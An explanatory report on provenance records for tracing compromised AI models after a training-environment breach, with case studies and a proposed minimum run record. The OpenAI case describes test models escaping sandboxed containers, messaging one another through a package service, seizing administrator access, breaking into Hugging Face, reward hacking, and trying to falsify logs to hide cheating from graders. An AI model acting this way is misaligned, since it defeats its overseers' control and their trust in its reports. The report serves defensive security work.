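# Tracing affected models after a training environment is compromised: provenance records for training runs and base models

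## Training environments, derived models and provenance records

Suppose an organisation that trains AI models learns that an intruder controlled its training cluster for two weeks in March. It needs to work out which of its models it can still trust. Any model trained on the cluster in those weeks may be compromised, and so may any model later derived from one of them. By the time anyone notices the intrusion, the organisation may have used one of the affected models as the starting point for a customer-service model, compressed another to run on phones, and used a third to write training examples for a new model. These later models could carry the damage even if they were produced on clean machines.

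To find the affected models, the operator needs a provenance record for every model it holds, showing what went into the model, what process produced it, and where and when. The operator first uses the places and dates to identify the directly exposed models. The two weeks in March are the exposure window, the period during which the training environment may have been under an attacker's influence. A model is directly exposed if, during that window, the operator trained or modified it in that environment or stored it there without integrity protection. The operator then uses the recorded inputs to trace which other models were derived from those. The directly exposed models and everything derived from them form the affected set, whose members may or may not have been damaged.

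### What an intruder can change

A training environment is the machines, software, accounts, storage and data pipelines used to train or modify a model. The operator did not write most of that software. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examines a representative AI stack built from 48 open-source projects, which pulled in 11,508 further packages, for a total of about 392 million lines of code. The stack also covers data collection and serving, but the training part alone includes the machine-learning framework, the library that passes numbers between processors, the drivers, and the container image (a packaged software environment) in which the job runs.

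*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), describes stage by stage what an intruder can attack. The intruder can corrupt the training data while the pipeline is importing or cleaning it, alter the training software so that it writes out the wrong weights, or use access to storage to overwrite the weights directly. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, by Stokes, England and Kane (2021), called these attacks data poisoning, software poisoning and model poisoning, respectively.

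A training run, meaning one execution of a process that produces or changes model weights, can last for weeks. Engineers therefore regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one moment of the run, and restart from the latest one after a failure. If an intruder has replaced that file, the run resumes from the intruder's weights, even if its code and data are clean throughout. Stored weights can also be replaced after training ends, so the dates of a run do not settle whether its model is exposed. A model that finished training a year before the break-in is still suspect if its only copy was on the cluster's disks during the break-in and nobody can show that the file is unchanged.

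The intruder may also have been able to edit the logs that the operator hopes to use to trace the affected models. Chaudhuri and colleagues list tampering with provenance records before anyone signs them among their open questions.

A compromised training environment sometimes just makes a model less accurate, which ordinary testing will probably catch. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour planted in a model, is harder to catch because it appears only under conditions the attacker chooses.

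### How one model comes from another

A base model is a trained model used as the starting point for another. A derived model is any model whose weights, training data or training signal came at least partly from an earlier model. There are seven common ways for this to happen.

| Derivation | What happens | What the new model depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training continues from a base model's weights on a smaller, more specialised dataset | The base model and the dataset |
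| Separately stored adapter | The base model's weights stay fixed, and training produces a small extra file of weights | The exact base model and the dataset |
| Merging | Software combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging, without further training | Every source model |
| Distillation | A "student" model, usually smaller, learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" | The teacher and the dataset used for the imitation |
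| Quantisation | Software rewrites the weights at lower numerical precision, to save memory and time | The original model and the conversion software |
| Training on another model's outputs | An earlier model writes or labels some of the training examples | The earlier model, by way of the dataset |
| Training against a reward model | A second model scores the new model's answers, and training favours answers that score well | The base model, the reward model and the ratings behind it |

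Some derived models are easy to overlook. An adapter file contains none of the base model's weights, so a search for copies of those weights will miss it. The adapter is useless without them, and Cesarano and Monperrus note that loading an adapter onto a different version of the base gives undefined behaviour. A quantised model usually keeps the name of the original, so two teams can both report that they run "the 70-billion-parameter model" while running different files, one of which passed through conversion software on the compromised cluster.

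Distillation, training on outputs and training against a reward model can all affect a new model without passing it any weights from the earlier one. A reward model is particularly easy to leave out of an inventory because customers never use it. But it takes the place of a human rater, and Chaudhuri and colleagues want rating processes in the provenance record because a malicious rater could reward wrong answers. A tampered reward model could do the same. How readily damage spreads through each of the seven routes is an empirical question, and the operator can investigate only the routes that someone recorded.

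The linked records form a lineage graph, with models and datasets as nodes and derivations as arrows. Stokes and colleagues pointed out that such a graph can be followed in either direction. An investigator can trace forward from a compromised model to its descendants, or back from a misbehaving model through its ancestors. There may be many ancestors to check, because merging and distillation give a model several parents.

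### Hashes, model cards and bills of materials

Several other kinds of document accompany models, but an operator may have all of them and still be unable to tell which models the March intrusion affected.

A content hash is a short value, computed from a file, that changes if the file changes. If the operator hashed a stored model before the break-in and kept the hash out of the intruder's reach, they can check whether the model is still the same file. A hash can't show whether a model trained during the exposure window was backdoored, because a backdoored checkpoint also has a valid hash. Cesarano and Monperrus write that the hash "reveals nothing about the process that produced it".

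A model card briefly describes a model, how its developers trained it and what it is good for, so that people can decide whether it suits their purpose. According to *TAIBOM* (2025), a proposal for machine-readable descriptions of AI systems, model cards do not list known vulnerabilities in the model or its components.

An AI bill of materials comes closer. It is a machine-readable list of a model's or AI system's components, such as datasets, base models and software, and an engineer can use one to find every system that includes a faulty library. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published a voluntary set of minimum elements for these lists. The set includes a hash of the model, but it puts lineage in a general "model description" alongside capabilities and known limitations. *TAIBOM* finds a related weakness in SPDX and CycloneDX, two widely used bill-of-materials formats.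 Both can attach a known vulnerability to a software component, but neither links it to the training processes or models that depended on that component.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for describing how software was built, defines provenance as verifiable information about where, when and how something was produced. Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish provenance from a bill of materials and from lineage. A bill of materials lists what is in a product, while signed provenance also covers how the product was made. Lineage, as machine-learning engineers use the word, is the history of transformations that led to a dataset or model, and provenance adds information about the infrastructure. An operator with a compromised cluster needs that information because lineage alone can establish that model B came from model A, but not that A was on the affected machines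 during the compromise.

The boundaries between these documents are not fixed, and a sufficiently detailed bill of materials could hold everything in a provenance record. Chaudhuri and colleagues leaned towards provenance but left open which of the two the industry should adopt. Whichever is used, it needs to let someone look up a cluster and a pair of dates to get a list of models, then look up each of those models to get its descendants. Signing either document makes it an attestation, which is a signed statement about how a model or other file was produced.

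### Why a lost record is hard to replace

A software company in the same position can examine the suspect program and rebuild it, two fallbacks that a model developer mostly lacks.

Examining a model works badly because nobody can infer intent from its weights. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and configuration files, whose behaviour people can infer by inspecting them, from trained artifacts, whose behaviour they cannot. Testing does not solve this problem, because a tester sees a model's responses to only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and an attacker who plants a backdoor chooses conditions that the tester is unlikely to try. The difference from software is one of degree. In an October 2023 blog post, Google likened inspecting a model to reverse-engineering an executable to find malware. Reverse-engineering is also slow and unreliable, though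 it sometimes finds the malware.

Some software projects maintain reproducible builds, in which the same source code and tools always produce an identical file. If a company suspects its build server was compromised, it can rebuild the program on a clean machine and compare hashes, and a mismatch reveals the tampering. Training runs can seldom be reproduced this exactly, because computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of a sum affects its result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits long sums across thousands of parallel lanes, and the order in which it combines them can vary between runs. The differences are tiny, but they compound over many training steps. An operator who repeats a suspect run on clean machines will therefore usually get different weights even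 if nobody tampered with the original, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering.

Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that training provenance "cannot be reconstructed after the fact", and that the record made at the time is the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint was produced. Their further claim that training is inherently non-reproducible is too strong. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, reviews the obstacles and judges full reproducibility difficult but not impossible, and two recent projects support this. In one, described in the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek used training software that performs additions in a fixed order, "with minimal performance overhead". The engineers wanted this mainly for debugging.

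Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish determinism, where a computation gives the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, where it gives the same result on different hardware. Reproducibility is much harder to achieve because processors from different makers treat very small numbers differently, produce different random numbers from the same seed, and round either once or twice when they multiply and add. The team wrote software that forces a single convention for each of these, and used it to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens (fragments of text). Anyone can replay any step of the run on a single ordinary machine and compare the result with the published one, bit for bit. Training ran about five times slower than with optimised standard software, and computing a hash of the run's state at every step slowed it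 further, by more than a fifth.

Repeatable training cannot replace a lost provenance record, because replaying a run requires the information in that record, including at least the training code, the exact data and its order, the settings and the random seeds. Operators can use a replay to test whether a surviving record is true, but only if engineers made the training repeatable before the run began. Even a successful replay does not show that the model is safe, since replaying a run that used poisoned data will reproduce the poisoned model.

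Rerunning the job therefore will not recover a missing record. Researchers are working on ways to infer from a model itself whether it descends from another, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as "inferring model heritage". These methods may identify an unrecorded parent model, but they will not show which machines ran the job or in which month.

### Origins in software security

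The idea of tracing damage through records comes from software. In 2020 intruders planted malicious code in the update process of SolarWinds, a maker of network software, and reached thousands of companies and the US government. The Log4Shell flaw followed soon afterwards. It was in a Java logging library that sat as many as twelve layers down among the components of other programs. Chaudhuri and colleagues draw two separate concerns from these incidents, tampering and tracking dependencies. A compromised training cluster raises both, because someone may have tampered with a model and other models may depend on it.

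After about a decade of work on an internal system that let only reviewed, traceable software run in its data centres, Google published a version for outsiders in 2021 as SLSA. In the same year, Stokes and colleagues at Microsoft proposed signed manifests for datasets, software and models, with a pointer from each fine-tuned model back to its pretrained parent. Their design has the links needed to trace affected models, but it was meant to prevent poisoning. It depends on the computers running it, including their operating systems, being secure, which an operator cannot assume after an intruder has controlled the cluster.

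Google's October 2023 post applied SLSA to models by treating training as a "build" and training data as a "dependency". It observed that provenance would let users identify which models to retrain after a flaw was discovered in a machine-learning framework. In the April 2024 white paper, Chaudhuri and colleagues extended the point from accidental flaws to attacks. They argued that because models are opaque and expensive to build, developers need complete provenance, which developers could use after an attack on the training platform to "quickly identify which models need to be analyzed and retrained". The white paper does not develop this idea much further. It gives no procedure for computing the list of models, and Google was then still adopting signed provenance for its own models. In a later Google post, *Same same but also different*, Chuvakin (2025) explicitly included derived models,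 noting that if a pretrained model has a security flaw, the models that incorporate it may be at risk too, and that provenance is the means of finding them.

Provenance records are mostly missing between organisations. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train many image generators, and recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus write that nobody could list those models automatically because no software connected the dataset to its derivatives. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) similarly reports that a public warning can identify a model with known vulnerabilities, but that there is no mechanism for finding out how far the model has spread.

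## What recent compromises required investigators to establish

In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used software library. They reached companies including Mercor, which supplies training data to leading AI developers. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets. The companies involved have published a good deal about what the intruders stole, but much less about whether they altered any model, dataset or training run.

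An investigator has to treat theft and tampering separately, because copying a dataset does not harm the models trained on it, but editing it may have damaged all of them. Stolen credentials can allow tampering later. For example, a thief with a key to the storage that holds a company's weights can come back and overwrite them, so the exposure window stays open until the company cancels the key.

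### The malicious LiteLLM releases

LiteLLM connects applications to AI services from many providers. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared on PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install packages. The LiteLLM team believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that ran in LiteLLM's release pipeline. The attackers then uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, bypassing the normal release process and leaving LiteLLM's source code unchanged.

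According to LiteLLM's notice, the packages were live on 24 March from 10:39 UTC for about 40 minutes, until PyPI quarantined them. In the same notice, LiteLLM warns that anyone who installed it between 10:39 and 16:00 may be affected, and provides search scripts that cover 08:00 to 12:44. It does not explain the differences. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) also gives 40 minutes, but dates the release to 27 March, when LiteLLM only updated its notice. An investigator who searched only that date would miss installations from 24 March. It is safer to search for the version numbers on any date from 24 March onwards, because a company's internal package mirror or a saved container image could have kept a malicious copy long after PyPI removed it.

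The malicious code collected credentials from the machine, including cloud keys, database passwords and login keys for other machines, and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM has not reported that the code changed training code, data or weights. In version 1.82.7, the code ran when a program loaded the library. In 1.82.8, according to The Next Web, it ran whenever any Python program started, so a training job could have triggered it without using LiteLLM if the package was installed in the same environment. As far as anyone has reported, the job would still have produced the same model. The risk to models came later, from the systems attackers could access with the stolen credentials.

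To find out which models were exposed to that risk, a company would have to establish which machines installed the package, which credentials were on them, which storage those credentials could write to, and what anyone wrote there before the company cancelled the credentials. LiteLLM tells users to look for affected systems by checking local environments, build pipelines, container builds and deployment logs, and to replace every credential found on those systems. Its instructions do not mention training jobs or models.

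Even finding the affected machines is hard, because many users never chose to install LiteLLM; another package pulled it in. The notice therefore includes two scripts, contributed by users, that search the logs of past jobs on GitHub and GitLab (services that many companies use to build and test software) for the two version numbers. The scripts skip a job without warning if its log has been deleted or they lack permission to read it, so "No matches found" can mean either that the jobs were clean or that their logs couldn't be read. The scripts also miss versions written with two equals signs, as in "litellm==1.82.7", the standard notation in Python, and they don't cover training clusters whose jobs run outside those two services.

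LiteLLM was able to do much more to clear its other releases. It downloaded the published files for versions 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, hashed them, searched them for traces of the attack and compared their contents with the corresponding source code. It then published the hashes of the releases it confirmed were clean, so users can check an installed copy against them in seconds.

### The breach at Mercor

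Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM. Neither Nolan nor The Next Web reports when the intruders entered Mercor's systems or when Mercor shut them out.

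An extortion group called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data from Mercor. The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the group's claims. Its customers were mostly worried about losing trade secrets, since a data supplier knows how they select and label their training data. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running.

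Both articles describe theft, and neither reports that anyone altered training data, but neither reports a check that would rule it out. Intruders who could copy Mercor's datasets may also have been able to edit them, depending on which accounts they controlled. Such edits would not affect data that a customer had copied to its own storage before the breach, but they could affect later deliveries, so the customer would need to know which training runs had used each one. A hash that the customer computed on arrival would match the edited file. To detect the edit, the customer would need a hash that Mercor had made when the experts finished their work and had kept out of the intruders' reach.

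LiteLLM's notice and the two articles on Mercor describe no customer that traced its training jobs in this way.

### The intrusion into OpenAI's research infrastructure

The intruders in July were OpenAI's own models. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the models were running as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks, in containers that were meant to have no internet access. They could reach only a few things, including an internal service that supplied software packages. They used this service to leave messages for one another and exploited flaws in it to get onto the internet, where they looked for the answers to the test.

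OpenAI used the same container system for training, so a training environment was also compromised. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. The models practised in these containers. OpenAI's report does not establish whether the machines that updated the weights also relied on the compromised package service.

The length of the exposure window depends on which event marks its start. The earliest file OpenAI knows agents wrote to the package service dates from 20 April. By 26 May agents were using the service to reach the internet, and on 26 June they gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July and started a rebuilt version the next day, but agents were on the internet again by 8 July. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster. An alert that day led OpenAI to begin shutting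 down the tests, and by 20 July OpenAI had blocked new ones. At the time of the alert, the intrusion had lasted 23 days counting from the first administrator access, or three months counting from the first known file.

An internal team had already noticed some of the activity in late May, and on 27 June responders traced a network scan to an ExploitGym test but advised that nobody needed to stop it. A decision on 5 July to preserve the compromised service's storage before rebuilding it helped the later investigation. That is probably how OpenAI could date a file from April.

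On 19 July alone, the agents read 956 secrets from the system where OpenAI keeps its credentials and took access tokens for the platform that builds and tests the container system's software.

The clearest case of tampering began on 9 July, when an agent caused the package service to store a container image of the agent's choosing under the name of a trusted one. A job that requested the trusted image could then have received and run the substitute. OpenAI confirmed the substitution and found no evidence that any other job had fetched or run the substitute. To trace the effects of tampering, investigators need to link a particular file to a time and to the jobs that used it.

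OpenAI published no equivalent finding for anything else the agents could have changed. From 26 June to 4 July they could run commands on the service that supplied packages to training and test containers, but the technical report doesn't mention any check of the packages supplied in those days, or any check for changes to stored weights or datasets. There is no sign that the agents tried to alter weights or datasets, and their activity was overwhelmingly aimed at solving the test, but OpenAI's published evidence does not rule out such changes.

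### Damage without altered files

One of the models behind the intrusion had already changed for the worse during training, without anyone needing to edit its code, data or weights. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it trained several research models in May and June while agents were misusing the package service. One of them, Internal Model 1, later drove most of the attack on Hugging Face.

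In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it reach the stored original, copied it, and received a reward, which made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed one of the runs that contributed to Internal Model 1 and found that this sort of probing had become more common as training went on.

Internal Model 1 counts as directly exposed because OpenAI trained it in an environment that the intruders were already manipulating, even though the intruders were copies of the model itself. A provenance record containing only hashes would not have revealed the problem, since every file could have matched what the engineers intended. OpenAI found it by using automated monitors to review logs of what the agents had done and written across millions of training attempts.

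The models sometimes tried to erase or falsify their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automated graders. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate their tool-use records affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors.

### Which OpenAI models could have been affected

By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all known work involving the family of research models responsible and locked their weights. On 29 July it shut down another little-used checkpoint from the family that it had only just identified, so its first list of checkpoints had evidently been incomplete.

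On 25 July OpenAI also stopped training and running models derived from the main research model. Among the incidents described here, this is the only published example of a company tracing a suspect model's descendants. OpenAI did not name those descendants, say how many there were or explain how it found them. It also did not say whether "derivative" included models whose only connection to the research model was training on its outputs.

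OpenAI's public assurances mostly concerned which models had taken part in the attack. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that no model planned for upcoming release was involved in exploiting Hugging Face. That leaves open whether any of those models had trained in the affected environment. According to the technical report, agents in rare cases learned to use improvised communication channels during the training of "some OpenAI models", but the report identifies only Internal Model 1.

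OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after a model from the same family had helped break into OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. OpenAI describes the two as distinct models with different post-training, the later stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model. That rules out one way Astra could have inherited a problem, but it does not rule out distillation, training on an earlier model's outputs, or training against a reward model.

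OpenAI evidently takes some of those routes seriously, since its plan after the incident includes stronger filtering of model-written training data that could introduce bad behaviour, and safety tests for teacher models used in distillation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes encryption and stricter access controls for Astra's checkpoints. Encryption mainly protects the checkpoints from theft, while access controls can limit who overwrites them.

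METR and Redwood Research (2026) sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days to study how the models had behaved. This outside review focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. Its scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, which are the parts of the episode that matter most for deciding which models to trust.

### Hugging Face's models and datasets

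Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, and gained administrator-level access to parts of its computing clusters. OpenAI's technical report records that they downloaded four private code repositories, some private data and many credentials. They also proposed a change to a private repository, but the proposal was closed without being merged.

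Anyone who downloads base models needs to know whether the agents changed a public model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). The company made a stronger claim about its own container images and published packages, which it said it had "verified" as clean. How much the lack of evidence shows depends on how thorough the search was, and the disclosure does not describe how Hugging Face checked the models.

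Hugging Face had detailed evidence of what the intruders had done. It used AI agents to reconstruct the sequence of the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, and later that month it gave a fuller account in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). A complete log of this kind can reveal an attempt to change a model.

On 10 July an agent found 14 exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, all with permission to write to the site. If it had used one to replace a model file, the change would have looked like the owner's own update. OpenAI's report describes agents writing to public dataset repositories, but no case in which they altered a public model. To rule out such a change, an investigator would need to list everything those 14 accounts had changed and ask the owners which changes were theirs.

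### PyTorch in 2022 and ByteDance in 2024

An earlier attack affected users of PyTorch, a leading machine-learning framework. Between 25 and 30 December 2022, people who installed its nightly test version on Linux could receive a malicious package in place of one of its components. An attacker had uploaded a package with the component's name to PyPI, and the standard installer used it instead of the genuine one on PyTorch's own server. PyTorch's maintainers warned that the malicious package copied system information and files, including login keys. The stable releases were unaffected, and the known harm was theft, as with LiteLLM.

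In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with the training of models in a research project, and said it had dismissed the intern in August. It denied that its commercial models were affected and called online claims about the scale of the damage exaggerated. Its statement did not list the affected runs or checkpoints. Insider interference is difficult to trace because the insider has legitimate access, so investigators have to separate the harmful changes from ordinary work done under the same account.

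### The facts each investigation needed

| Case | Software and machine images | Accounts and storage writes | Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Every machine and container image with version 1.82.7 or 1.82.8 | Credentials on those machines, and writes made with them to weights or data | From 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026 until the owner cancelled the credentials |
| Mercor | Machines that installed the malicious package | Accounts able to edit datasets, and any edits before delivery | Start and end of the intrusion, and the date of each delivery |
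| OpenAI | Packages and container images supplied to each job | The 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, the stolen secrets, and writes to checkpoints and datasets | At least 26 June to 20 July 2026, and from 20 April for training runs that used the package service |
| Hugging Face | Container images and published packages | The 14 exposed user accounts, the stolen internal credentials, and changes made with either | From 10 July 2026 until cancellation of the credentials |
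| PyTorch | Machines with the affected nightly version | Credentials on those machines, and writes made with them | From 25 December 2022 until cancellation of the credentials |
| ByteDance | Code and checkpoints that each run loaded | Changes made under the intern's account | The whole period of the intern's access |

Ordinary logs often record these facts too vaguely to be useful. A configuration file that lists "litellm" without a version number does not show which version a machine received on 24 March. A log that identifies container images only by name would have recorded OpenAI's substituted image as the trusted one, whereas the image's content hash would have exposed the switch.

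Investigators need to know when a run fetched each package, image and checkpoint, as well as when the run began. The LiteLLM scripts select jobs by start time, so they would miss a job that began at 07:00 and installed the package at 10:45. A training run may also reinstall software each time it restarts.

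## Recording a training run and its inputs

The investigators in those cases needed to know what each job had loaded, where it had run and when. A record of about a dozen items per training run would give them this information, if software wrote it while the job was running. Most of the items, such as the hash of the container image, exist somewhere on the cluster during the run but are hard to recover a month later.

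### The minimum record

| Field | What to record | Question an investigator can answer with it |
|---|---|---|
| Run identity | A unique identifier, and the identifier of any run that this one continues | Which logs, alerts and checkpoints belong together? |
| Times | Start, end and every restart, in UTC | Did any of the run fall inside the exposure window? |
| Hosts | The cluster and the individual machines | Did the intruder control a machine that did the work? |
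| Container image | Its content hash, and when the job fetched it | Did the job receive a substituted image? |
| Libraries | Exact version and hash of every package, and when the job installed it | Did the job install LiteLLM 1.82.7 or 1.82.8? |
| Code and settings | The code commit (the identifier of one exact version of the source code), any uncommitted edits, and the configuration | Did the job run code that someone had altered? |
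| Account | The account that started the job, and the person or program behind it | Did someone start the run with stolen credentials? |
| Datasets | Version, hash and time of reading | Did the run read a file after someone tampered with it? |
| Parent models | The hash of the exact checkpoint of each one | Does the model descend from a suspect checkpoint? |
| Type of derivation | Fine-tuning, merging, distillation and so on | By what route could damage have arrived? |
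| Other contributing models | Hashes of reward models, and of models that wrote, labelled or filtered data | Could a suspect model have influenced this one without passing on weights? |
| Outputs | Hash, location and time of writing of every checkpoint | Which files came from this run, and has anyone changed them since? |

Here is a filled-in record for an invented run on the cluster in the opening example. Suppose the intruder controlled that cluster from 2 to 16 March.

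```
run           support-ft-0412 (continues support-ft-0411)
started       2026-03-12 08:10 UTC
finished      2026-03-13 21:40 UTC
hosts         cluster-a: node017, node018
image         sha256:5be1…   fetched 03-12 08:12
packages      lockfile sha256:c07d…   installed 03-12 08:13
code          commit 7fa3…, no uncommitted edits; config sha256:19aa…
account       svc-support-train, started by employee 2291
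datasets      support-chats v14        sha256:d2c8…   read from 03-12 08:31
              written-complaints v3    sha256:60f7…   read from 03-12 08:31
parent        checkpoint sha256:e41a… (output of support-ft-0411)
derivation    fine-tuning, all weights
other models  reward model: none
              data writer: complaint-writer v2   sha256:b83e…
outputs       step 2000   sha256:3d90…   written 03-12 23:05
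              final       sha256:f6b2…   written 03-13 21:38
```

A lockfile is a list of the exact packages a job installed, with their hashes. The hosts and times are enough to identify both output checkpoints as directly exposed. If the intruder had controlled a different cluster, the investigator would instead check whether the parent checkpoint or the model that wrote the complaints came from that cluster.

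If a run used no reward model, the entry "reward model: none" is clearer than a blank. A blank could also mean that nobody recorded the reward model, and a careful investigator would have to assume that it did.

The model that wrote the complaints belongs in the dataset's own record. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend that engineers who clean or transform data before training save the result as a separate dataset, with its own provenance document linked to the original. The run's record then needs only the dataset's hash, which anyone can follow to the earlier model. Repeating the model's hash in the run's record saves a step, but it doesn't help the next team that trains on the same dataset.

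An operator has no run record for a base model downloaded from another organisation, and should write an import record instead. This should give the publisher, the download address and exact revision, the time of download, the account and machine that downloaded the model, the file's hash on arrival, and any provenance the publisher supplies. The hash can reveal only changes made to the file after it arrived.

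Lists of fields drawn up for other purposes omit some of these. Google's internal catalogue, as Chaudhuri and colleagues describe it, holds a name, a unique version identifier, dates of creation and update, the format, the location, the owner, documentation and a SHA-256 hash (a standard type of content hash) for every model and dataset. None of those fields identifies a parent or a machine. Google links each job to the exact version it read separately, through loading libraries that use the version identifiers. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, 2026) lists fields for explaining models' behaviour and covers data in much more detail, including who labelled the data and who carried out each preprocessing step, with dates. But its list has no hashes, and it includes the provenance of a pretrained parent only "if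 applicable and available".

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives similar guidance in general terms. Its practice PS.3.2 is to collect, safeguard, maintain and share provenance data for all components of each software release. For AI, this includes a model's "components and derivatives" and the libraries, frameworks and pipelines used to build it. The guidance gives PS.3.2 medium priority and does not list the fields to record, so an organisation could follow it without recording a host or a start time. It also ties the practice to releases. An operator that kept records only for releases would have had none for a model like OpenAI's Internal Model 1, the research model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face.

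*Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of how long it takes to trace a model's parents without records. The team searched for models built on PLIP, which matches pathology images to text. PLIP's developers had used 32,000 images from LAION-5B, the dataset later found to contain child sexual abuse material. The team read papers, technical reports and model cards, taking at least two hours to review each candidate. The whole search took more than 60 hours and found four healthcare models.

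The paper's proposed remedy is the unified model record, a machine-readable file that links a model to its upstream models and datasets and includes its version number and evaluation results. A developer who builds on a well-documented foundation model can reuse that model's record and add only what is new. Volunteers would maintain the records in a public repository, much as they maintain indexes of software packages, and companies could keep private records that link to the public ones. Software could then warn the owners of downstream models when someone finds a fault upstream. The repository held just over 50 records at the time of the paper.

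An operator could use records like these to find a suspect model's descendants. They would be less useful for finding the directly exposed models, because the required properties do not include where or when training took place. The volunteers may also be outsiders, who can record only what a model's developers disclosed.

### How finely to record the data

A record can identify a dataset only by its address, or it can include a hash of every example. In 2024, Google was still weighing the trade-offs between these extremes, according to Chaudhuri and colleagues.

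| What the record holds | Size | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's address | One line | Which runs were pointed at the dataset | Whether the contents had changed by then |
| One hash of the whole dataset | 32 bytes | Whether two runs used identical data | Which part differs |
| A hash of each file | 320 kilobytes for 10,000 files | Which files someone changed, and which runs read them | Which examples in a file changed |
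| A hash of each example | 160 gigabytes for five billion examples | Whether a particular example was in the dataset | Whether a slightly different copy was |

An address alone is weak evidence of which data a run used, because a dataset's contents can change while its name stays the same. Chaudhuri and colleagues observe that engineers clean, copy and extend datasets, often without giving the result a new version number. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of an outside vendor that changes its cleaning procedure, which silently changes the customer's dataset unless the customer recorded the state of the source when it collected the data.

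Computing any of the three kinds of hash requires reading the whole dataset once. One processor core can hash roughly a gigabyte per second, so 100 terabytes would take about 28 hours on one core, or under half an hour on 64 cores if the storage could supply data fast enough. The operator can avoid a separate read by hashing each file as the data pipeline writes it. The resource requirements of the three kinds otherwise differ mainly in storage. The 160 gigabytes in the table is for a dataset the size of LAION-5B, at 32 bytes per hash.

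The run record can hold a single hash instead of all 160 gigabytes if the operator arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree. Software hashes every example, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value remains, which goes in the run record. For five billion examples the tree has 33 levels, so to prove to an outsider that a given example was in the dataset, the operator supplies 33 hashes, or about a kilobyte, and the outsider recomputes the path to the top. The operator still has to keep the individual hashes somewhere to search them.

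Hashes of training examples match only exact copies. If the pipeline removes a stray space from a document before hashing it, a search for the original document will find nothing. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest using Croissant, a standard format for describing datasets, to put data into one consistent form before hashing. They also point out that some data, such as search logs that a service writes continuously, never has a fixed version. For such data, the simplest approach is to save and hash a snapshot of what the run used, though this takes extra storage.

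A hash of each file is usually enough to trace an intrusion. If the intruder edited file 812 at 14:00, the operator needs to know which runs read that file after 14:00, and can treat every example in it as suspect. Hashes of individual examples are worth recording when the concern is about particular items, like the images in LAION-5B. They would also help a customer of a data supplier such as Mercor pick out the altered examples in a delivery and keep the rest.

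A dataset's hash covers everything the run could have read, which may be more than it actually read. A run that stopped early might never have reached a compromised file. To clear a checkpoint on those grounds, the operator needs to know the order in which the run read the data and how far it had got when it saved the checkpoint. This requires saving the random seed and the position in the dataset with each checkpoint.

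### Capturing the record automatically

Busy engineers will not reliably fill in a dozen fields by hand. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways for software to do it.

One way to record a training run is to build logging into the libraries that jobs use to read datasets and save checkpoints. Whenever a job loads a model through such a library, the library writes an entry. The entries are easy to interpret because the library already handles models and datasets as named objects. However, it is hard to cover every way a job might read or write a file. If an engineer copies a checkpoint with an ordinary command-line tool, the library writes no entry.

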